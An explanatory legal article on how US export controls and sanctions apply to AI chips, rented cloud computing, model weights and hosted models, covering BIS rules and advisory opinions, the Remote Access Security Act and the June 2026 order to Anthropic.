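# Export controls and sanctions on AI model hosting and cloud computing: what a provider can be ordered to restrict

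## The laws involved and the services they reach

Export controls restrict which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, and who may receive them. Economic sanctions restrict dealings with particular people, companies and countries, whether or not anything crosses a border. Legislators wrote both with shipments and payments in mind. Since October 2022 the United States has widened its export controls on advanced AI chips, chiefly to keep them from China, and in 2026 it began restricting services that customers use over a network. In June the Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models. In November it began requiring licenses for chips in data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries.

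Neither export control law nor sanctions law has a category for AI services as such. The restrictions a government can order depend on what the provider supplies, and providers supply AI in several quite different forms.

### Chips, computing time, weights and answers

A customer can buy the hardware. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and a few rivals design and which server makers and distributors resell. The customer can instead rent time on chips that stay with a compute provider. The provider may be a large cloud such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, or a specialist GPU-rental firm such as CoreWeave. Lawyers often call this rental service "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS). The customer brings its own programs and data, and may well use the machines to train its own model.

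A customer who wants a finished model has two further options. One is to download the model weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says in a footnote that the weights and the model's architecture together are the entire working model. Anyone who has the file can therefore run the model. If the developer lets anyone download the weights, the model is called an open-weight model, and the file is usually on a repository such as Hugging Face. The other option is to use a hosted model, which stays on its developer's or a cloud company's machines and answers requests through an app or a programming interface (API). The user sends a prompt and gets a reply, but never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code.

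These forms differ in what a provider can take back. A compute provider can close an account within minutes, and Anthropic could withdraw its two models worldwide in June because they were hosted. Nobody can recall a weights file from computers that already have it. One company may also supply several forms. Google, for example, rents out chips, publishes the weights of some models and hosts others. An order that names only the company, or even the model, therefore doesn't specify which activities must stop.

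### Export controls: the movement of items

The main statute behind US controls on dual-use items (civilian products that also have military uses) is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers and enforces the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains.

The EAR mainly control items, which BIS defines as commodities, software and technology. The definition does not include services, and this omission causes much of the difficulty in applying the EAR to cloud computing.

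US export jurisdiction over items is very wide. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (EAR) covers all items in the United States and all US-origin items wherever they are. It also covers foreign-made products with more than a set share of controlled US content, and some foreign products that derive directly from US technology. The threshold is generally 25 percent by value, or 10 percent for a few heavily embargoed destinations, and some sensitive products are covered if they contain any controlled US content. A US-origin GPU in a Malaysian data center therefore remains subject to the EAR years after it left the United States. The rules exclude published information and software, which matters a great deal to anyone who offers open weights.

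Sending an item subject to the EAR may or may not require a license, depending on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what it will be used for.

Each entry on the Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a short code that identifies a type of item and leads to the controls on it. BIS's *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* explains that the first digit is one of ten categories (3 is electronics, 4 is computers) and the letter is one of five groups (A is equipment, D software, E technology). Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labeled EAR99, and most of them can be sent to most places without a license. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion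 Rule, gave the weights of certain advanced closed models their own entry, ECCN 4E091. BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not remove the entry until November 2026.

BIS sorts destination countries into groups. Country Group D:5 consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, among them China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong. The AI rules usually name Macau alongside D:5. Some controls now also depend on where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese group counts as Chinese, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). "D:5 company" here means any company that is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is.

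A license is permission from BIS for an export or other regulated activity. A license exception is a standing permission in the regulations that anyone who meets its conditions can use without applying. How hard a license is to get depends on BIS's review policy, which changes over time. For example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved license applications for certain chips going to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

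End-use controls require a license because of who will use an item or what they will use it for, even if the item is otherwise uncontrolled. They typically apply when the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. BIS defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, and it infers that awareness from willful avoidance of the facts, so declining to ask does not protect a provider. According to Baker McKenzie, BIS warned in 2025 guidance that giving access to advanced chips for training AI models could trigger these controls where the training might serve military-intelligence or weapons purposes in D:5 countries or Macau. The EAR also reach services to a limited extent, because BIS regulates certain activities of "U.S. persons" anywhere in the world that relate to nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, or to military intelligence, even when no item is involved.

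Some restrictions depend on the recipient's nationality. Under the EAR, a foreign person is any individual who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee. The term also includes foreign governments and any organization not formed under US law. An engineer in California on a work visa is a foreign person, and so is a French bank, but the bank's US-incorporated subsidiary is not.

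### Sanctions: dealings with people and countries

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets a President who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat restrict a broad range of economic dealings. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers most of the resulting sanctions. It freezes the assets of people and companies it lists and runs embargoes on whole countries or regions.

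Sanctions can apply even if no item is transferred. According to the Harvard Law Review, IEEPA extends to dealings in any property in which a foreign national has an interest, and OFAC's Russia sanctions already cover certain "cloud-based services". Sanctions law therefore provides a stronger legal basis for restricting services than the EAR does, but it is narrower in other respects. China is not under a general US embargo, so OFAC's rules do not restrict most ordinary Chinese customers, the very customers the chip controls target. The Berman Amendment, which has no counterpart in ECRA, also bars the President from using IEEPA to restrict trade in "informational materials", though it is unsettled whether a model or its answers qualify.

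Export controls and sanctions overlap, but a provider that complies with one may still violate the other. BIS warns in its rules that OFAC may prohibit a foreign subsidiary's export even when it contains too little US content for the EAR to apply.

### How an order to stop reaches a provider

The most visible instrument is a published rule, which binds everyone it describes. A rule can take effect with little warning. The November 2026 rule took effect four days after BIS (2026) announced it, before the public comment period ended.

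BIS can also require a single company to get a license for specific transactions by sending it an is-informed letter. OFAC has no direct equivalent. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment without making them public, often before issuing a general rule. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was an is-informed letter.

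BIS can license a shipment of GPUs with conditions on where they will run and who may use them, and breaching those conditions is itself a violation. The U.S. Code's *Penalties*, the section of ECRA on violations, requires anyone who has made a statement to Commerce in connection with a license to report any material change in the facts, even after the license is approved. A data center operator that told BIS it had no Chinese customers would have to notify BIS if it later signed one.

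Sometimes the government targets the customer instead. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions that others may not supply without a license, and a listing can subject even trivial goods to controls. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) describes a California manufacturer that sold about $400,000 worth of polyvinyl alcohol brushes, through distributors, to two listed Chinese companies. BIS charged 18 violations and settled for a suspended penalty of $1.7 million. But a listing restricts the supply of items, and it is far from obvious that this stops a listed company from renting computing time or querying a hosted model.

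That argument is weaker against a sanctions prohibition. When OFAC blocks a person, US companies generally have to stop supplying that person with anything, including services. OFAC can also ban a class of service to an entire country, as it has with some cloud services to Russia.

### Penalties, and liability without fault

Civil penalties under the two statutes are nearly the same. The maximum for a violation of the EAR is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to BIS's *Penalties*. The maximum under IEEPA is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to Thompson Hine's *Department of Commerce Adjusts Levels of Civil Monetary Penalties for 2025* (2025). Both dollar figures date from January 2025 and still apply. Agencies normally raise them every year for inflation, but Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty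 Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told them not to because a government shutdown had left statisticians without the October 2025 price data that the formula requires.

The size of the sale determines which alternative sets the maximum. The brush manufacturer's 18 violations would carry a maximum of at least $6.7 million at the current figure, about seventeen times what the brushes were worth. For large contracts, the maximum is twice the value of the transaction. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* reports a penalty of $252.5 million against Applied Materials, a maker of chipmaking equipment, which was exactly twice the value of its unlawful shipments to China and the most the statute allowed. Most settlements are well below the maximum, but BIS's enforcement chief, David Peters, has called the present limits insufficient, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls,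 Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. ECRA's penalty section does not address how to count violations involving a hosted model that answers thousands of requests a day.

A criminal violation of ECRA carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The limits are the same under IEEPA, according to CustomsMobile, which reprints OFAC's regulations. Both statutes apply these penalties only to people who act "willfully".

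The civil provisions do not contain that word. ECRA lets the Secretary of Commerce penalize "each violation", and CustomsMobile's *Penalties*, another of the OFAC reprints, provides for a civil penalty on anyone who violates a prohibition or causes a violation. Under this standard, called strict liability, a company can be fined even if it honestly believed a sale was lawful. Good faith can affect the amount of the fine, since ECRA allows BIS to weigh culpability and cooperation, but it is not a defense to the violation.

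Where a rule prohibits an act only if the company has certain knowledge, as end-use controls generally do, a company without that knowledge has not violated the rule. Providers rely heavily on this qualification. A distributor that sells a GPU with no reason to suspect a forbidden end use has not violated the end-use control, although it may still have violated a control based on the chip's ECCN and destination. The qualification does not extend to OFAC's blocking sanctions, so a cloud firm that unwittingly serves a blocked person is liable.

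BIS can also revoke a company's licenses or deny its export privileges, which makes it unlawful for anyone else to take part in an export transaction with that company. In urgent cases, BIS issues a temporary denial order without hearing from the company, for up to 180 days at a time and sometimes longer on renewal. A denial could well harm a compute provider that depends on a steady supply of US chips more than a fine would.

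### Where the law is settled

The EAR readily covers the sale of a physical chip. It is harder to apply to rented computing power, because BIS has historically not regulated mere remote access to an item that stays in place. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes a bill that would expressly give BIS that power. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, and in March it was pending in a Senate committee. The November rule instead attaches the license to the chips in the data center.

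The law's reach is most disputed for hosted models. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a prompt and its reply as a release of the model's technology, but the June order makes sense only if BIS can license access to the model. In the table, "settled" means that the law's basic reach is not in serious doubt, though its application to a given customer may be.

| What the provider supplies | Usual supplier | Export controls (ECRA, EAR) | Sanctions (IEEPA, OFAC) |
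|---|---|---|---|
| Physical chips | Chip designers, server makers, distributors | Settled. Advanced chips have their own ECCNs; the license depends on destination, user and use. | Settled. No sales to blocked persons or, without authorization, to embargoed countries. |
| Rented computing power | Large clouds, GPU-rental firms | Disputed. BIS has long treated rental as a service outside the EAR, but end-use controls and the November 2026 rule restrict it indirectly. | Settled. Sanctions cover services, and the Russia rules name some cloud services. |
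| Downloadable weights | Developers, repositories | Partly disputed. Published software is outside the EAR; unpublished weights are probably controlled technology, but no ECCN now names them. | Disputed. Weights may be exempt "informational materials". |
| Answers from a hosted model | Developers, large clouds | Disputed. The June 2026 order assumed that access needs a license; critics deny that access is an export. | Partly disputed. Hosting is a service, but the answers may be exempt "informational materials". |

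## When remote access counts as an export

BIS can require a license for an export, so a dispute over a cloud service or a hosted model usually starts with whether an export has taken place. The answer depends on a few terms defined in the EAR. The core definition predates cloud computing, but BIS revised the wording in 2016, partly to address data that companies store on others' servers.

### The definitions

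BIS regulations define an export first as an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", in any manner. Emailing a controlled chip design to Munich or carrying it there on a laptop is an export, even if the person who opens it there is American. A reexport occurs when someone ships or sends an item covered by the EAR from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in the item's end user or end use within one foreign country. A Malaysian data center that sells its US-made GPUs to a company in Thailand is reexporting them, while a sale to another company in Malaysia is an in-country transfer.

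The definition of export also covers "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. This is called a deemed export, and BIS treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An Iranian-born engineer who later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian, and her employer needs a license only if it would need one to send the same material to Canada. The equivalent outside the United States is a deemed reexport.

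The deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, the form of a program that computers run and people mostly can't read. An American company can therefore let a foreign employee in Texas run a controlled program without a deemed-export license, although it may need one to show her the source code, the readable form that programmers write. Sending the object code to her home country would still be an ordinary export.

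Technology or source code is "released" when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that "reveals" the technology or code, or when someone exchanges it with a foreign person orally or in writing. In the commentary accompanying its *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), BIS wrote that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release because it reveals nothing. Briefly seeing a piece of equipment is not necessarily a release either. Some commenters wanted the regulation to require that an inspection "actually" or "substantively" reveal technology, but BIS declined, saying its intent was already clear. BIS could therefore abandon its best-known statement against treating potential access as release more easily than if the statement were in the binding text instead of the commentary.

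Under the 2016 rule, if a hacker steals controlled designs from a database, the hacker is responsible for the release, not the company that stored them. A company that hands over a password knowing that this will lead to an unauthorized release needs the same authorization it would need for the release itself. *Export Controls Evolving for Infosec Threats to Cloud, SaaS, IaaS, AI Platforms* (Todd, Chandler and MacCallum, 2024) describes a 2023 correction in which BIS clarified that, for passwords and similar access information, "software" includes object code.

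BIS went further in December 2024 by requiring the same authorization for software license keys as for the software or hardware they allow someone to use. The provision is about license keys, and applying it to a cloud customer's login would stretch its wording. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), still distinguishes remote use from the supply of a license key.

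Sending or storing unclassified technology or software is not an export if the sender encrypts it end to end to a specified standard, gives no third party the means to decrypt it, and does not intentionally store it in a D:5 country. A developer can back up encrypted weights in Ireland on these terms. Running a model there is harder to fit within this exemption, because the machines need the weights unencrypted, and a cloud company that holds the key is a third party. A developer that hosts its model abroad has therefore probably exported the weights to the data center, regardless of how the rules treat its users' prompts.

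### BIS's three opinions on cloud computing

Between 2009 and 2014, BIS applied its rules to cloud computing in three advisory opinions, which are letters answering a company's question about facts the company describes.

The first came in January 2009, when BIS (2009) considered companies that let customers store data or run programs on large pools of computers. BIS reasoned that the provider ships and transmits nothing to the customer, so supplying computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, and the provider has no duty to ask a customer's nationality. The provider is also not the exporter of data the customer produces and takes away. But BIS said that sending the customer non-public software is an export, and that non-public manuals or technical advice can be controlled technology. A US provider also needs a license if it knows that its service will directly assist certain missile, chemical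 or biological weapons activities.

In the same letter, BIS gave providers a less favorable answer about License Exception APP, a standing permission to export certain computers on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or over a network. BIS decided that the condition still applies when the buyer uses the computer in a cloud service, except in pooled systems where nobody could tell which machine a customer was using. So BIS already thought in 2009 that it could restrict remote use through the conditions it sets on hardware exports, and the November 2026 rule on data centers rests on the same idea.

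The second opinion, dated January 11, 2011, in BIS's list of *Advisory Opinions*, concerned cloud providers' foreign IT administrators in the United States, who might be able to reach controlled data that customers had stored. According to Latham & Watkins, BIS concluded that a provider needed no deemed-export licenses for these administrators because it was not the exporter of its customers' data. Nixon Peabody (2011) pointed out soon afterward that the first two opinions put the burden of compliance on the user. This reasoning is of little use to a model developer for its own weights, because the developer owns them and decides which of its staff may open them.

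In November 2014 BIS considered software that users run on a server without downloading it, now usually called software as a service (SaaS). The user sends data to the server, which processes it and returns the result. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) found no export of software in this arrangement, even for encryption software that certain foreign governments would need a license to receive. DeButts (2014) thought the opinion completed the guidance for companies serving customers abroad. But BIS also said, without elaborating, that "there may be export of technology in this context".

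Export controls on software have mostly been about losing control of a copy. A foreign user who downloads a program can keep the copy, take it apart and pass it on, and the US company can no longer switch it off. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* objected that a foreigner who runs Adobe Photoshop on a US server uses it just as if he had installed it at home. This is a fair description of what he can do while he has access, but he doesn't have a copy he can keep.

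All three opinions are limited to their facts. The company that requested an opinion in 2008 told BIS that it could not see the programs its customers ran. A company that hosts its own model, by contrast, has chosen the program and can usually examine prompts and answers. BIS confirmed more generally in its 2016 rule that the EAR do not regulate services, except for the weapons-related activities of US persons and the servicing of an item involved in a violation.

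### Five cases

Suppose a robotics firm in Jakarta rents GPUs in Virginia. The chips stay in Virginia, so under the 2009 opinion the provider has exported nothing, however advanced they are. The same is true for a firm in Shanghai, unless an end-use control or a sanctions rule applies. But the customer will want to download the trained model's weights, and that sends data out of the United States. BIS holds that the customer, not the provider, exports that data. Yet BIS also noted that a user abroad can't be the "exporter", which the regulations define as a person in the United States, and it did not say who the exporter is in that case.

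The 2014 opinion clearly covers a Brazilian architect who runs hosted design software on a US server. The provider could still export something by accident. National Law Review warned that some platforms load code into the memory of the user's computer to run faster, which is a transmission of software. Non-public instruction manuals raise the problem BIS identified in 2009.

If the architect downloads model weights from a server in Oregon, the download is plainly a transmission out of the United States. A download from a server in Frankfurt would be a reexport, provided the weights are subject to the EAR. Whether either download needs a license depends on what kind of item the weights are and whether the developer has published them.

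A foreign engineer who opens unpublished weights in a California office receives a deemed export if the weights are technology. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) calls the weights "the actual technology item itself", and Harvard Law Review also treats access to them as probably a release. Giving the engineer a copy is probably enough even if nobody learns anything by looking at billions of numbers, because the definition covers "otherwise transferring" technology as well as releasing it. A better defense would be that weights resemble object code, which machines execute and people can't read, in which case the deemed-export rule does not apply to them. An engineer who is permitted to open the file but never does so has only potential access.

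Finally, a translator in Lyon types a prompt into a chatbot that runs in Virginia and reads the reply. She receives no weights or source code, and the exchange is much like the hosted software of 2014. Under BIS's published positions, this is not an export of the model. Two arguments support the opposite conclusion.

### The argument from distillation

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. A company can send a hosted model a very large number of questions and use the replies to give its own model similar abilities. Harvard Law Review expected Commerce to build an argument on this possibility, which runs roughly as follows:

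1. A release takes place when controlled technology reaches a foreign person through inspection or an exchange.
2. What a frontier model has learned is controlled technology.
3. A customer with enough answers can reproduce much of what the model has learned.
4. Access to the answers therefore gives the customer the technology, and providing access is a release.

Anthropic has repeatedly warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extracted capabilities from its models by systematic querying, which gives the third premise some support. The Harvard Law Review essay disputes that the conclusion follows from it. A user who could distill a model has potential access to what it has learned, and BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access is not a release. The essay also compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, which engineers can sometimes do, with much labor and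 imperfect results. The EAR still exclude object code from deemed exports, so the essay argues that a chat shouldn't count as a release of the model just because a user could distill it.

The analogy works best for foreign users inside the United States, because object code sent abroad is an export like any other software. In the case of the translator in Lyon, no part of the model has left Virginia, which is a more direct reply than the analogy. A distilled copy is also a new set of weights that the customer made on its own computers.

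If the person who uses the access causes the release, as in BIS's account of stolen passwords, then the customer who distills a model is responsible, and the provider is liable only if it knew what the customer was doing. That reasoning would support action against accounts that send millions of suspicious queries, but it is a poor basis for treating every foreign user's prompt as an export.

### The argument from controlled answers

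The second argument leaves the model aside and looks at what it writes. Rozenshtein set it out three days after the June order:

1. Under the EAR, "technology" includes information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item.
2. Some answers contain such information, for example instructions that would help someone build controlled tools for cyberattacks.
3. An answer goes to the user. If the user is abroad, it is a transmission out of the United States, and if the user is a foreign person in California, it is a written exchange.
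4. A provider whose model gives such an answer has therefore exported technology.

This argument avoids the question of whether anything is released to the user, since the user plainly receives the answer. It also fits the 2014 opinion's caveat that hosted software might involve an export of technology. Rozenshtein considers the argument arguable for specific categories of dangerous output, but doubts that remote use of a model is itself an export. To justify cutting off all foreign users, he writes, Commerce would have to show that the developer's safeguards can't block the dangerous answers. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the safeguards could do this.

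Harvard Law Review replies that the June order named two models but no outputs, and did not specify which controlled items the outputs would help anyone build. Answers that a model has not yet written are also only potentially accessible. Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), makes a similar objection about the missing items. It adds that ECRA defines technology as information "necessary" for an item's development, production or use, whereas the EAR use "required". The general definition in the EAR, which Todd and colleagues reproduce, also uses "necessary", but many entries on the Commerce Control List cover only technology "required" for a listed item. That narrower test is limited to information peculiarly responsible for the item's controlled performance, and general programming help would seldom meet it.

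This is the stronger of the two arguments, but it is not enough to justify a blanket restriction. It applies to each answer separately, and an answer that only repeats published information is not subject to the EAR. A provider could comply by filtering a few subjects and still serve foreign customers on all others.

Lawyers disagree about how far the June order went. Mayer Brown reads it as treating access through an API as a release, which contradicts three opinions that the industry has relied on and that BIS still had on its website. In its paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, says this is unclear. The order referred to sending or taking the model out of the country, and IAPS infers, mainly from Anthropic's decision to shut off access, that the company thought the order covered remote use.

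### The Remote Access Security Act

Supporters of the bill that would give BIS express power over remote access are mainly concerned about rented chips. IAPS calculates that if Chinese customers rent as much computing power as reports suggest, equivalent to about 670,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China's total access to advanced AI computing would rise by about 60 percent.

The House passed an earlier version of the *Remote Access Security Act* in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. The House text defines remote access as a foreign person's access, through a network connection and from a different location, to an item subject to US jurisdiction under the Export Control Reform Act. The definition applies only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of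 the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition includes reckless and negligent access, but the bill does not lower the mental state that prosecutors must prove for a crime.

The bill then adds remote access to the activities the government can control under ECRA, which already include exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The additions to the penalty section also cover companies that provide the access. BIS would first have to write rules on which items, users and uses need a license, so no customer would lose service on the day the bill became law.

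The House definition covers any foreign person, including one already in the United States, so a French student in Boston who uses a server in Virginia could fall within it. Some members seem to have had a narrower bill in mind. In the debate reproduced in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Representative Michael Baumgartner said that remote access meant access by persons from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the text the House passed has no such limit.

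The Senate bill, S. 3519, does include that limit. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced the bill in December 2025. Their version of the *Remote Access Security Act* covers only items on the Commerce Control List, and only when a "foreign person of concern" uses them from outside the United States through a cloud infrastructure service. Senator McCormick's office (2025) gives the example of a Chinese firm that wants to rent a cluster of chips. According to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk, the authority would end after ten years.

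| | House bill (H.R. 2683) | Senate bill (S. 3519, as introduced) |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to US jurisdiction under ECRA | Items on the Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| User's location | Anywhere other than where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
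| Service | Any network connection | Infrastructure as a service |
| Rented GPUs | Yes | Yes, for the listed users |
| Hosted models | Apparently yes, if the model is an item | Apparently not |
| End date | None | Ten years after enactment |

IAPS considers the Senate bill too narrow, because a Chinese company could train a model on a managed platform instead of renting bare machines. It recommends that the bill also cover platforms on which customers develop, train or run AI models. It also suggests that if Congress wants BIS to control access to hosted models, Congress should say so and set limits.

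The Senate bill was still in the Banking Committee when IAPS wrote, after the June order. On June 25, FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, urged Congress to act on the two bills.

### How much the bill proves about present law

Critics of the June order treat the bill as evidence against the order. Mayer Brown argues that the bill reflects lawmakers' judgment that BIS needs more authority to regulate remote access, and Rozenshtein sees it as a sign that the House thought existing law fell short. Lawler, one of the bill's sponsors, told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". McCormick, another sponsor, has said that BIS has no authority to require a license when someone trains a model on US chips remotely.

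Other supporters were more careful. Representative Gabe Amo said that present law does "not explicitly cover" remote access, which leaves open the possibility that it does so implicitly, and IAPS describes the bill as clarifying BIS's authority. Legislators often write a power into law to end an argument about whether it already exists. The bill has also passed only the House, and courts give little weight to unenacted bills when they interpret an earlier statute. House members' views in 2026 are weak evidence of what Congress meant by "export" in 2018.

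BIS's own conduct is better evidence. For more than a decade it told companies that remote use was not an export, and they built their businesses on that advice. When BIS acted to restrict rented computing power in November 2026, it applied the license requirement to the chips and largely kept its older position on access. If BIS had been confident that it could license remote access directly, it could have written a simpler rule. BIS can still change its interpretation, but it would have to explain why "release" and "transmission" now cover something it had long said they did not.

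This evidence from Congress and BIS has little bearing on the argument about controlled answers. The bill covers remote use of an item that stays where it is, whereas an answer is sent to the user. BIS can already require a license for an answer that contains controlled technology.

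## Whether a model is a controlled item, and what publishing its weights changes

Even a clear export needs a BIS license only if the thing exported is an item subject to the EAR. The code that defines a model's architecture and the code that runs it are clearly software. The weights are harder to classify, and governments most want to control them because BIS considers the rest of an advanced model much easier to find or reconstruct.

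### Software, technology or neither

The EAR define software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out. Weights are numbers that a program loads and calculates with, not instructions.

Weights fit the general definition of technology if the item in question is the working model, since nobody can operate the model without them. This reasoning is slightly circular, because it treats the weights as information about a product of which they are the main part. A developer might argue that weights are just data, neither software nor technology. ECRA lets BIS control only commodities, software and technology, so if a court accepted this argument, BIS could not control weights at all. A court seems unlikely to accept it, given how broad the definition of technology is.

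BIS called AI models "software programs" in the preamble to the AI Diffusion Rule, but listed weights as technology in the same rule. The classification matters mostly for a developer's foreign staff in the United States, since the deemed-export rule covers technology but not object code.

ECRA defines technology using the word "necessary", which limits what BIS may add to the Commerce Control List. Many existing entries use the narrower word "required", which limits how far they reach. ECCN 4E001, for example, covers technology for developing certain tools that generate or deliver intrusion software (programs that break into computers). A frontier model can help someone write such a tool, but the entry would cover its weights only if they were peculiarly responsible for what makes the tool a controlled one. That would be hard to show for a model that people also use to draft contracts and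 debug payroll systems. A model that a company had fine-tuned only to write exploits would be a much better candidate, though even then the entry exempts vulnerability disclosure and the response to cyber incidents. BIS could therefore probably list weights under the statute, but it can't easily fit a general-purpose model into an existing entry.

### What an unlisted model can still need a license for

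As of December 2026, no ECCN specifically lists model weights. Unpublished weights that are subject to the EAR are therefore EAR99, the label for unlisted items, unless the model is unusually specialized.

Unlisted models can still need a license. Almost any item needs one to be sent to Cuba or North Korea, or to most companies on the Entity List, and the end-use controls for weapons programs and military intelligence also cover unlisted items. The June 2026 order to Anthropic cited the military-intelligence control, according to the Harvard Law Review, so it did not depend on the model having an ECCN.

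An American developer would need a license to send one advanced GPU to an ordinary company in Shanghai, but it could send the same company the weights of a closed frontier model without one, unless the developer knew of a forbidden use or BIS had told it in writing that it needed a license.

### ECCN 4E091, the one attempt to list weights

BIS once closed this gap, at least formally. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, created ECCN 4E091 for the unpublished weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations. BIS considered training computation a reasonable proxy for capability. It set the threshold at that level because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers.

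The entry included a method for counting training operations. In its example, training a simple model with N parameters on D pieces of data takes 6ND operations, because each piece of data requires two operations per parameter to produce an output and four to correct the weights. By this method, training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens (fragments of words) takes about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. Fine-tuning counted toward the total. BIS also anticipated that developers would train small models on a large model's answers. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations used to generate that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it.

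Sending such weights to any country required a license. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied places, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could use a license exception to store them anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries if they met security standards. Most other applicants faced a presumption of denial. BIS also claimed jurisdiction over weights that foreign developers trained abroad on chips subject to US controls.

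With the rule, BIS added a warning for compute providers to its list of red flags, the circumstances that should make an exporter ask questions. Suppose the American subsidiary of a Brazilian company rents GPUs in Ohio and trains a model above the threshold. The provider exports nothing when it hands over the weights, because the subsidiary is a US company in the United States. But the subsidiary could then send them to São Paulo. BIS considered that risk substantial, and warned that if the subsidiary did so without a license, the provider might have aided and abetted a violation. It expected the provider to ask whether the customer planned to export the model, and if so to apply for a license or tell the customer that it needed one.

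BIS wrote that the rule put no new restrictions on access to models through apps and APIs, which it described as a way for the rest of the world to benefit from the most advanced models. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, reproduces the regulations, including the conditions for foreign data centers that wanted approval to receive chips in bulk. Under those conditions, API access would become prohibited only if BIS put equivalent restrictions on computing resources inside the United States.

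Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave up enforcing it two days earlier. BIS did not formally rescind it until *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule on data centers. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear in the meantime which parts were still valid.

When Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, 4E091 was still in the regulations, although the Harvard Law Review essay treats it as already removed. Commerce could in theory have invoked it, but that would have meant reviving a rule it had disowned. It would have gained little, since a license requirement for moving weights does not stop foreigners from using a model whose weights stay in Virginia.

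### What BIS could use now

ECRA allows BIS to write a new entry for weights without advance notice or public comment, as BIS did in 2025.

BIS also has a faster, temporary way to control unlisted items, the 0Y521 series of ECCNs. The Y stands for whichever letter applies, so software would be 0D521 and technology 0E521. Commerce, with the agreement of the Defense and State Departments, must find that the item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justify the control. BIS then names the item in a published rule, and exporters need a license to send it anywhere except Canada. The classification lapses after a year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to a permanent entry, and a lapsed item goes back to EAR99.

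BIS has used the series for AI before. In January 2020 it put software for training neural networks to analyze geospatial imagery under 0D521, and it later extended the control. That entry covered only software with a specific list of technical features. An entry for frontier weights would need its own definition, and a threshold based on training operations would raise the same counting problems as 4E091. BIS could avoid those problems by naming particular models, but it would then have to amend the entry whenever a developer released a new one.

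Any listing of this kind would tighten control over where developers store weights and who can copy them. It would not settle whether a chat with a hosted model is an export or apply to weights that a developer has published.

### What counts as published

Section 734.7 of the EAR excludes unclassified software and technology that someone has made available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. The section's examples include public libraries, websites open to anyone, and subscriptions that anyone can buy, so material can count as published even if people must pay for it. Published material is outside the regulations entirely, not classified as EAR99, and the Entity List and the end-use controls on items do not apply to it.

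The easiest case is a repository that offers a weights file to everyone. The file is published, so neither the developer nor the repository needs an export license when someone in Beijing downloads it, even if that person works for a company on the Entity List. Sanctions are governed by separate rules. Taking the file down later would achieve little. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, has pointed out that users can keep sharing their copies.

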